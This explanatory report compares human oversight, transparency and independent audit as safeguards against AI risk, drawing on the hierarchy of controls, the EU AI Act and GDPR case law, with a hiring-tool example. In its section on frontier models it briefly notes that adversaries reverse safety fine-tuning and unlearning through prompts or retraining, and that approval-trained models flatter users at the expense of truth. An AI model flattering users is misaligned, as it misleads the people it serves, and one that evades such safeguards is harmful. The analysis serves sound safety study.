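# Human oversight, transparency and independent audit: how safeguards against AI risk are ranked and combined

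## Three safeguards and what it means to rank them

Laws, technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies repeatedly include three safeguards to make harm from AI less likely or less serious. Human oversight means that people supervise a system and can overrule it, transparency means disclosing information about the system, and independent audit means that outsiders check it. Lawmakers, engineers and researchers disagree about which deserves priority. Some would rather redesign the system than rely on any of the three, and some refuse to rank them and ask for several layers at once, which engineers call defence in depth.

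Part of the disagreement is about words. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" for roles that have very little in common as safeguards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the examples of an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

### Risk and what lowers it

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online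 text of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, defines risk as the same combination of probability and severity.

For AI, the notion of harm has to be broader. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written in support of the Act, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It deals only with the risk a system poses to other people, which companies easily confuse with the risk to themselves. In a rival ISO definition, reproduced in *Risk* by the EU's railway agency (ERA), risk is the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad. That definition suits a firm weighing its own prospects better than a person whom the firm's software may harm.

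A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the probability or severity of a harm, whether or not it succeeds. By contrast, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "mitigation" only for actions that do make a risk less likely or less damaging. Evidence is needed to show whether a given review, notice or audit does either.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Because some risk always remains, ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where a society's values determine what is tolerable. The draft European standard requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the AI system, to set criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify an acceptable level.

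### A hiring tool with 500 errors

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 job applications. The tool marks each one "invite" or "reject" and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk categories, as the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) shows.

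The probability of an error doesn't fully describe the risk, because the 500 errors differ in their consequences and in whom they affect. When the tool invites unsuitable people, the employer wastes an interview, but the interviewer will probably notice the mistake. When it rejects suitable people, they leave the process without an interview that might reveal the mistake. If the wrong rejections are random, many people each lose one chance among several. If they fall mostly on older applicants, the same 5% error rate amounts to discrimination, and those applicants may face the same tool at the next employer.

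### Who acts, on what, and when

Human oversight acts on single decisions or actions. It means people with the information, authority and time to question, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly requires at least one person to monitor the system's operations, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more broadly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, adding a "systemic" layer, where developers watch aggregate results and retrain the system, and a "compliance" layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. But the term usually refers to people overseeing a system at run time, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), and that narrower sense keeps oversight distinct from audit.

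In the hiring case, a recruiter reads the tool's rejections before the letters go out. The tool may be unable to reject anyone until the recruiter approves, which Baum and Laux liken to a gate, or the letters may go out unless the recruiter steps in, which they liken to a switch. They reserve the word "oversight" for the switch, and argue that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is part of the process and oversees nothing. One recruiter can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that running a process compromises the distance needed to judge it.

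*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, knowledge of when and how to do so, control over one's own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. By these conditions, the recruiter in either role needs a working override button, the application itself and enough time to read it, enough rest to think clearly, and a stronger wish to get the answer right than to clear the queue.

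Transparency works indirectly. The provider or the employer discloses something to users, affected people, regulators or the public, and any reduction in risk depends on how they respond, or on what the discloser does because it expects a response. The employer might tell applicants that software screens them, publish the 5% error rate with a breakdown by age and sex, and explain how to ask for a second look. These disclosures don't change any of the 500 assessments. Someone has to act on them, for example a rejected applicant who appeals, a regulator that opens an inquiry, or the next employer, which buys a different tool.

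Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, studied eight major American disclosure schemes and concluded that such policies work only when both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it make it part of their everyday decisions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) applies a similar test to disclosure about AI training data, requiring that readers understand the information and that consumers who dislike what they learn can go elsewhere. Job applicants often can't, because someone who needs work can seldom avoid every employer that uses a screening tool.

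Independent audit examines the whole system and its other safeguards from time to time. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing how far stated criteria are fulfilled. ISO's term includes a company's audits of itself as well as audits by customers and outside bodies, but an independent audit requires an auditor outside the control of the system's maker. For the companies that build the most capable AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such auditors to verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with access to nonpublic information.

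An auditor of the hiring tool might draw 1,000 of the 10,000 applications at random and have experienced recruiters reassess them. The auditor should find about 50 errors, give or take about 13, and can check whether they cluster in one group. The auditor can also read the logs to learn whether the employer's recruiter ever overrules the tool. The sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it does not identify the other 450 or so people whom the tool misjudged. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

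ISO/IEC's examples of risk reduction measures include supervision, information for use, protective devices and training, but not audit. The omission makes some sense, since an audit lowers risk only if someone acts on it.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting

A safeguard can prevent an error, detect it, or correct it. Better training data for the hiring tool would prevent errors. An audit detects them and leaves the provider or the employer to correct them. The prospect of an audit, or of having to publish an error rate, may also prevent some errors if the provider fixes the tool beforehand to avoid embarrassment.

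Human oversight has to detect and correct errors in time. Baum and Laux distinguish oversight before an output takes effect from oversight afterward. A recruiter who reviews a week of an AI tool's rejections in one batch before the letters go out can still reverse any of them. If the same review happens a day after the letters go out, it can only improve the tool's future decisions, unless the employer is willing to reopen closed cases.

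The yield of a review is a chain of fractions. Let *a* be the share of the tool's errors that the recruiter looks at, *d* the share of those that the recruiter recognises, and *c* the share of recognised errors that the recruiter puts right before they take effect. The review then corrects

500 × *a* × *d* × *c*

errors. With everything reviewed (*a* = 1), 40% of errors recognised and 90% of those put right, that makes 180. If the recruiter has time for only a fifth of the applications, it makes 36.

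Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, of which there are 9,500. A recruiter who overturns 1% of these adds 95 errors, which cuts the net gain from 180 to 85. This is why the most demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe requires people to intervene when outputs are wrong and leave correct ones alone.

### What "comes first" can mean

A ranking of safeguards may be an order of preference for choosing among available measures. For example, the hierarchy of controls in safety engineering places removing a hazard by design above warning people about it. Designers can use this hierarchy to decide which kind of measure to consider first, but not to determine how much risk a particular warning removes.

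A ranking may also be an order in time. The provider can commission an audit before launch, the employer informs applicants when they apply, and the recruiter reviews the decision at the end. Gaube and colleagues remark that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard. "Final" describes its place in the sequence, and the last check before harm can be too weak to be decisive.

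The remaining sense is the amount of risk removed. This becomes ambiguous when two safeguards operate together, even though it sounds the most objective of the three. Suppose an audit leads the provider to repair the tool, which removes 60% of the errors, and a recruiter catches half of the errors that reach them. Suppose also that neither safeguard affects how well the other works.

| Counted in this order | Errors credited to the audit | Errors credited to the recruiter | Errors left |
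|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, then recruiter | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Recruiter, then audit | 150 | 250 | 100 |

The applicants are equally well off either way, yet the audit looks three times as valuable as the recruiter in the upper row and clearly less valuable in the lower one. Anyone who claims that one safeguard removes more risk than another therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing what each would remove alone or what each would add to the safeguards already in place. An employer who already has a recruiter in place needs the second comparison. Cost can also change the ranking, because a safeguard that removes fewer errors may remove more per euro.

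### Three things that pass for effectiveness

Suppose the employer's policy requires a recruiter to review every rejection, and the log shows full compliance with that duty. The recruiter flags 40 rejections as mistaken, which is a count of faults found. Of those 40 applicants, 25 get an interview in time, but the other 15 have already received their rejection letters. Only the 25 count as harm reduced, and even that figure assumes the recruiter was right about them.

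Studies and regulators call all three "effectiveness". An audit, as ISO defines it, measures compliance because it determines how far the criteria are met, so a perfect score means little if the criteria are poor. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, acknowledges that some regulatory settings use the likelihood of non-compliance as a stand-in for the likelihood of a hazard. This is practical because inspectors can check paperwork more easily than they can count prevented injuries, but it assumes a link between non-compliance and hazards, which is what most needs testing.

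Counts of faults are more relevant. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems in new models, which the developers addressed before release. Faults found and fixed are evidence in favour of outside checks, although they don't show how much harm the faults would have done. A count alone is harder to interpret. If the hiring auditor finds 80 errors this year after 50 last year, either the auditor has improved or the tool has got worse.

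Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This demanding standard is the right one, but often nobody can apply it. An employer, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so most wrong rejections are never discovered. Baum and Laux add that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so any threshold for effective oversight is partly a matter of judgment.

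### What the lists of safeguards contain

The most complete inventory of proposed measures comes from Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and research groups. All but 16 fitted into one of four groups: operational processes (295 measures), governance and oversight (248), transparency and accountability (171), and technical and security controls (101).

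The three safeguards do not correspond exactly to these groups. Governance and oversight mostly concerns boards, risk management and whistleblowers, and none of the 23 subcategories is specifically about a person reviewing individual outputs. Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 measures, but not all of them are independent audits. The examples in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* include third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and rewards for people who report bugs.

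The totals partly reflect how finely each document divides its advice, so it would be a mistake to read them as a ranking. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, while a California bill supplied ten. Only nine measures concern aligning models with human values, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier draft of the same work, calls alignment fundamental to addressing catastrophic risks. The frameworks also deal mainly with developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, and much less with an employer who has bought a screening tool.

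Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interaction effects, and many of the measures do not specify which risk they are supposed to reduce.

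## The case for design first, with oversight and information lower down

Safety engineers were using the hierarchy of controls to rank safeguards long before AI risk became a concern. Human oversight and information are near the bottom of this ranking. The first choice is to remove the hazard through design, and the second is to use a device that keeps people away from any hazard that remains. Warnings, rules and monitoring by staff come after that. Someone who applies this ranking to the hiring example would rather have the software company repair its tool than have a recruiter look for 500 mistakes.

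### Five levels and three steps

The workplace version of the hierarchy has five levels. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the American public health agency, lists them in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks for solvent-based ones.
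3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, stop the hazard from reaching the worker.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, is what the worker wears.

Product designers use a shorter version. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the basic definitions of harm and risk, gives the people who write safety standards an order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. Engineers call this the three-step method. It also appears in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and a draft revision describes it as iterative, meaning that the designer reassesses the risk and repeats the steps if too much remains. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, has the same three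 steps and adds training to the last.

IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, explains that a designer can eliminate a hazard by reviewing the work people do with a machine, as well as by changing the machine itself. According to CDC, elimination and substitution are often the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still in development. That is a good reason to put the duty on the company that builds a product, before it sells the first copy.

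### Why dependence on behaviour counts against a measure

Both versions rest on the premise that a measure fails more often when it depends on what people do. ISO/IEC reason that protection built into a product is likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail and users may defeat them or not follow instructions. CDC prefers the top three levels because they work "without significant human interaction". Gloves and respirators protect only workers who use them correctly and consistently, which takes continuing effort from them and their supervisors.

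A little arithmetic makes the premise clearer. Let *e* be the share of harm that a measure prevents when it works as intended, and *r* the share of occasions on which it does so. The measure then prevents

*e* × *r*

of the harm. Suppose a respirator blocks 95% of a dust, but workers wear it properly only 60% of the time. It prevents 57% of the harm. A ventilation hood that captures just 80% of the dust, but runs 98% of the time, prevents 78%. The hierarchy is a bet that differences in *r* usually outweigh differences in *e*.

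Putting design first can be the wrong choice. Suppose better training data would remove 30% of the hiring tool's 500 errors, or 150. That is more than the recruiter's net gain of 85, but less than the net gain of 180 from a more careful recruiter who left sound decisions alone. An employer has to measure to know which case it is in, and the hierarchy is most useful as a default for people who haven't measured yet.

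ISO/IEC also require guards and protective devices wherever safe design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. They do not allow a manufacturer to write a warning instead of fixing the product.

### What Article 9(5) requires

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text of the Act as amended in July 2026, a provider must reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Paragraph 5 sets out what the provider must ensure when choosing measures.

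Point (a) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The company behind the hiring tool might add training data on older applicants, or redesign the tool so that it can recommend people for interview but can't reject anyone. This test is demanding because it doesn't mention cost, although legal scholars disagree about how far the word "acceptable" allows a provider to weigh costs against benefits.

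Point (b) requires mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. For example, the provider could design the tool to hold back any low-confidence rejection.

Point (c) requires the provider to give deployers the information listed in Article 13, the Act's transparency provision, and to train them where appropriate. The employer would learn the tool's error rate and which groups it performs worse for.

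The paragraph ends by requiring the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely setting. A company that sells to small firms without a personnel department shouldn't design a tool that is safe only when used by an experienced recruiter.

However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer gives its recruiter ten seconds per application, the provider can warn against that and perhaps make the software slow the recruiter down, but it can't hire more recruiters. Other parts of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, deal with how people supervise the system.

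### Whether the Act sets an order

Readers of the Act disagree about whether the three points are ranked. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, Article 9 does not prioritise measures. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) treated the same three points in the Commission's 2021 proposal as first, second and third, and noted that they resemble the three-step method in Guide 51.

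VDE can point out that Article 9(5) omits the phrase "order of priority", which appears in Guide 51 and in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, where it introduces a very similar list. Article 9(5) says only that the provider must ensure all three.

Point (b) gives Schuett's reading some support because it concerns risks that "cannot be eliminated". A provider can't know which risks those are until it has tried to eliminate them, so design has to come before control measures. But nothing in the text ranks control measures above information. The provider must supply the Article 13 information however good the design is, so it is hard to see that information as a last resort. The most natural reading therefore puts design first and doesn't rank the other two against each other.

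The dispute has limited practical effect. A provider that sells a tool with a fault it could have fixed, and only adds a warning, breaches point (a) on either reading. The readings differ once the provider has done what it can in design and must choose between building a block into the software and adding a paragraph to the manual. It should build the block if it can under an ordered reading, but has more room to argue that a block was not "appropriate" under an unordered one.

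### The draft standard and the new dates

A European standard may settle the question in practice. Clause 9.1 of the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's AI risk management standard, is titled "Hierarchy of risk control" and has a subclause on how to apply it. In February, before that draft came out, VDE described the hierarchy as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then user information and training as a last resort. Later clauses cover verifying the measures and evaluating the remaining risk. The draft relies on a separate standard, also unfinished, for logging, transparency and human oversight.

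The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal advantage. Once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. A provider may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its system meets those requirements. For most companies, the hierarchy in the standard would probably matter more than the missing phrase in the Act.

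For now, prEN 18228 is a draft that may change, and it gives no such advantage. The German public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's text until 11 November 2026. The Commission asked for the Act's standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

Those delays moved the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the late standards as a reason why compliance had become harder than expected. It sets these dates for the high-risk requirements, including Article 9:

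| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through EU product law, such as safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers made these dates fixed. The Commission had proposed them as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if the standards and guidelines were ready, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

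Another rule in the same regulation could work against a design-first approach. Systems already on the market before these dates are subject to the requirements only if their designs change significantly afterwards. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider with an old hiring tool might therefore avoid Article 9 by leaving a mediocre design alone, since a thorough redesign would make the tool subject to it.

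The regulation also moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by sector-specific law rather than the AI Act. EU machinery law already requires manufacturers to apply its safety principles in the order given, so makers of AI-controlled machines must follow an explicit ranking however Article 9(5) is interpreted.

### Where oversight, transparency and audit belong

The three safeguards do not each occupy one rung. For the hiring tool, a reasonable placement looks like this:

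| Measure for the hiring tool | Five-level hierarchy | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can invite applicants but can't reject them | Elimination | Safe design |
| A simpler and more accurate scoring method replaces the old one | Substitution | Safe design |
| The software holds every rejection until someone approves it | Engineering control | Protective measure |
| A recruiter reads the application and decides | Administrative control | None; the employer acts during use |
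| The manual gives error rates and explains how to check results | Administrative control | Information for use |
| An outside auditor tests the tool | None | None; it verifies the other measures |

Human oversight should be split into the stop function and the person who uses it. A stop function is a protective measure, and ISO/IEC mention emergency stop equipment as a "complementary" one, meaning that it supplements guards but doesn't replace them. That seems right, because a stop button does nothing until someone notices trouble and presses it. The person who notices is closer to a working procedure. The three-step method doesn't cover that person because it is for designers, who don't control a supervisor at the employer's office. A provider can therefore build an excellent override button without having any influence over whether anyone uses it.

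Transparency towards deployers is information for use, which is the last step of the hierarchy. Other disclosures don't fit the hierarchy at all, because it ranks measures that act on a hazard and largely leaves out the pressures that lead companies to adopt them. If an embarrassing published error rate leads a provider to improve its tool, the reduction in risk comes from the design change, which belongs on the first step.

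Independent audit belongs beside the ladder for a similar reason. An auditor can check whether the design is sound, whether the block on rejections works and whether the manual is accurate. ISO/IEC class such checks as validation, which is separate from risk reduction. Ranking audit below design would be a mistake, because an untested claim of safe design may be worth little. The Act's conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the legal requirements, has the same supporting role.

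### When a warning may count as risk reduction

Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which was based on a strict reading of the directives then in force, medical-device manufacturers could not record a lower residual risk because they had given users information such as warnings. They had to reduce risk to an acceptable level through design and protective measures, and they still had to issue the warnings.

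Later ISO guidance distinguishes two kinds of information that a manual may contain. "Information for safety" covers how to avoid a hazard, for instance by disconnecting a device before cleaning it, and a manufacturer may count it as a risk control if there is evidence that it works. Disclosure of residual risk describes the danger that remains. It may help a doctor decide whether to use the device on a particular patient, but it does not make the device less dangerous. The 2017 regulation likewise ranks safety information last in its order of priority and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks.

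The distinction between instructions and disclosures applies well to AI. "Have a recruiter recheck every rejected applicant with a career break" is an instruction that might prevent some errors. "The tool is wrong in 5% of cases" is a disclosure, and a provider would be wrong to lower its risk estimate because it had printed that sentence. Article 9(5)(c) covers both kinds of information but does not specify how much risk reduction a provider can credit to either.

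### Evidence from hospitals, factories and farms

The hierarchy is so familiar that its users rarely ask for evidence. ISO/IEC appeal to "experience", and the CDC ranks the levels by "general effectiveness" without comparing them in any study.

In one of the few direct examinations of the hierarchy, *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (2018), Elisa Liberati, Mohammad Farhad Peerally and Mary Dixon-Woods studied hospital teams that were trying to make clinical processes safer. The hierarchy fitted the teams' work poorly. Some measures were hard to assign to a level, and measures classed as weak could be useful. The study was qualitative, so it can't establish how much harm each measure prevented, but it does undermine the habit of dismissing changes merely because they are procedural.

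Barcode scanners in hospitals show the opposite problem, a technical control that is weaker in practice than its label suggests. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system warns of a mismatch. Ross Koppel and colleagues reported in 2008 that nurses had found 15 types of workaround, such as keeping copies of patients' barcodes away from the patients. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medications they recorded. Many of the causes were practical problems that made it hard to get medicine to patients, such as damaged wristbands and failing scanner batteries.

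Factories have the same problem. Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed around 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. This fits ISO/IEC's warning that people defeat guards, and CDC's advice that a good engineering control should need little action from the user and not interfere with the work.

Sweden began requiring protective frames on new tractors in 1959. The frame keeps the driver from being crushed if the tractor rolls over, and the driver doesn't have to remember to use it. In a 1996 review of international experience, Bengt Springfeldt reported that Swedish rollover deaths fell from 17 per 100,000 tractors a year before the requirement to 0.3 by 1990. Other improvements in farming probably account for part of the fall, but a drop of that size is hard to explain without the frames.

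This evidence supports the premise better than it supports the labels. Tractor frames and barcode scanners are both engineering controls, but the frame works passively, while the scanner depends on nurses cooperating many times a day. Problems are more likely the more a measure requires people to do and the more it inconveniences them. An "approve" button in an employer's hiring software is more like the scanner than the frame, even though it is part of the software. None of these studies involved AI, and a machine guard protects against a hazard that stays the same from day to day, whereas an AI provider may change its model every few months.

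### Whether a model can be safe by design

For the most capable general-purpose models, the case for design first runs into a difficulty: nobody is sure what safe design would consist of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, try to follow Guide 51. They arrange safeguards by the level at which they act:

- Data-level measures remove dangerous material before training.
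- Model-level measures change the behaviour or knowledge of a trained model.
- System-level measures, such as monitors and filters, surround the model.
- Ecosystem-level measures include documentation and incident reports for people outside the company.

The order is meant to reflect relative effectiveness, with data at the top. Documentation comes last because it does not reduce risk directly. Human review is one response that a monitor can trigger, and a monitor's effectiveness is limited by that of the intervention that follows its alarm.

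The difficulties begin at the second level. Developers commonly make a model safer through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or ratings of good behaviour. Schuett gave fine-tuning a language model against toxic output as his example of the first step under the Act, and a separate safety filter as his example of the second. This classification seems obvious at first, since fine-tuning changes the product itself and a filter is added to it.

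But fine-tuning can be undone. Ziosi and colleagues report the same weakness in "unlearning", a set of methods meant to delete harmful capabilities from a trained model. These methods suppress the capability in most situations, but an adversary can bring it back with clever prompts or a little more training. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A measure that an outsider can reverse lacks the property that puts inherently safe design at the top of the ranking. It is closer to a removable guard, and it may be worse than an obvious guard if the developer relies on it and relaxes the other controls.

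Fine-tuning also depends on human behaviour. People rate the model's answers, and they make mistakes, disagree and favour answers that please them. Ziosi and colleagues note that models trained for approval tend to flatter users at the expense of the truth. The hierarchy is meant to avoid reliance on fallible people, but fine-tuning shifts that reliance from the point of use to the development team.

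How much this matters depends on who might attack the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, can retrain it. Users of a model that runs only on its developer's servers have fewer options, though they can still try hostile prompts. With the hiring tool, the main worry is error and bias rather than sabotage. A rejected applicant has no access to the model and can't reverse an improvement in its training data. The reversibility objection is therefore strong when the concern is misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and fairly weak when it is ordinary mistakes in a narrow system.

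The best reply to it is to go up a level and keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, first released in 2025. They filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to teach the models what had been removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

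Filtering training data is much closer to elimination, but it works only for some hazards. Ziosi and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering may robustly remove knowledge of complex subjects in science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. This may be because a model can't easily reconstruct specialised laboratory knowledge from the rest of its training data, whereas it needs to learn very little to be rude. Filtering also costs money and makes mistakes, and it is harder to do well because the internet contains many languages and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

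Filtering also doesn't help much with the hiring tool. Its provider can delete applicants' ages from the data, but the tool can still infer them from graduation dates, and no one can remove unfair treatment of older people by deleting a fact from a text. Eliminating that hazard means removing the tool's ability to reject applicants.

Even for biological weapons, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. The developer then has to control what the tool returns, which is a protective measure and ranks one step below design.

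## The case for human review as the essential safeguard

The hierarchy of controls puts a supervising person near the bottom because people tire, hurry and make mistakes. Supporters of human review usually accept this, but some argue that people still catch errors no machine would. Others argue that a person should be responsible for any decision about someone's job or liberty, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. These two arguments need different evidence and lead to different kinds of review.

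### What a person can see that the system can't

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A recruiter may likewise have information that the hiring tool lacks. The tool might mark an applicant down for an 18-month gap in employment, while the recruiter reads in the cover letter that the applicant was nursing a dying parent.

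*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists two hopes for human review: that people are better at judging unusual cases, and better at taking ethics and social norms into account. Either could be true of a particular recruiter and tool, but someone has to check. Meehl thought that formulas usually predicted better than clinicians, and later wrote with two colleagues that clinicians who can override a formula make too many exceptions.

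The argument that human reviewers can consider context that software misses also weakens as software improves. A hiring tool built on a current language model, for example, can read the cover letter too. If this were the only argument for human review, a good enough tool would make the reviewer unnecessary.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Software can't be held responsible for a decision the way a person can, by losing a licence or having to explain the decision to a tribunal. The employer is still legally liable for what its software does, which weakens this argument. But with a named decision-maker, someone has considered the particular case, and the applicant can ask that person for reasons.

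Signing off on a decision doesn't by itself make a person responsible for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* defines people as morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they can affect the outcome, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. A recruiter who sees only a score and an "approve" button doesn't meet these conditions. Similarly, in an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The argument from responsibility therefore requires a real review, but the reviewer doesn't have to outperform the machine.

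Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision. For example, an applicant may want to explain that the tool misread a foreign degree, and needs someone who can consider an unforeseen reason and change the result. A person is needed only for appeals, which takes much less time than reviewing everything. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each of 10,000 applications needs 500 hours. If 200 rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the recruiter needs 100 hours. But people who don't know the tool misjudged them won't appeal.

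The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the argument from dignity in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A program doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is, because it could never stand trial as a human judge could.

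Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, thinks the usual grounds for such a right are weak. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. This seems more persuasive for hiring than for criminal sentencing. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects after ten seconds hasn't received much respect, and would probably prefer an accurate tool. But a criminal sentence is also an act of public condemnation, and it is hard to see how a machine could condemn anyone.

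### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the AI Act's main provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This wording makes the overseer a backstop for the risks that remain, which fits the design-first view better than the view that human review is essential.

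The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the people on duty to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
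- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

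The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool, suspend its use if there is reason to think the tool presents a serious enough risk, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them.

Neither article requires a person to review every rejection. Unless the provider's instructions demand more, an employer could try to comply by appointing one trained supervisor who watches the overall results and has the power to intervene. That would do little to satisfy the argument from responsibility, because nobody would have considered the individual applicant.

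### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

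The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but refused to disclose the factors behind it or their weights, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the agency would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information to give one. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

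Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which human reviewers seemed to have done little. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The company claimed that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but nobody had heard the drivers' side (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to the barrister Turner (2023). It also concluded that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*).

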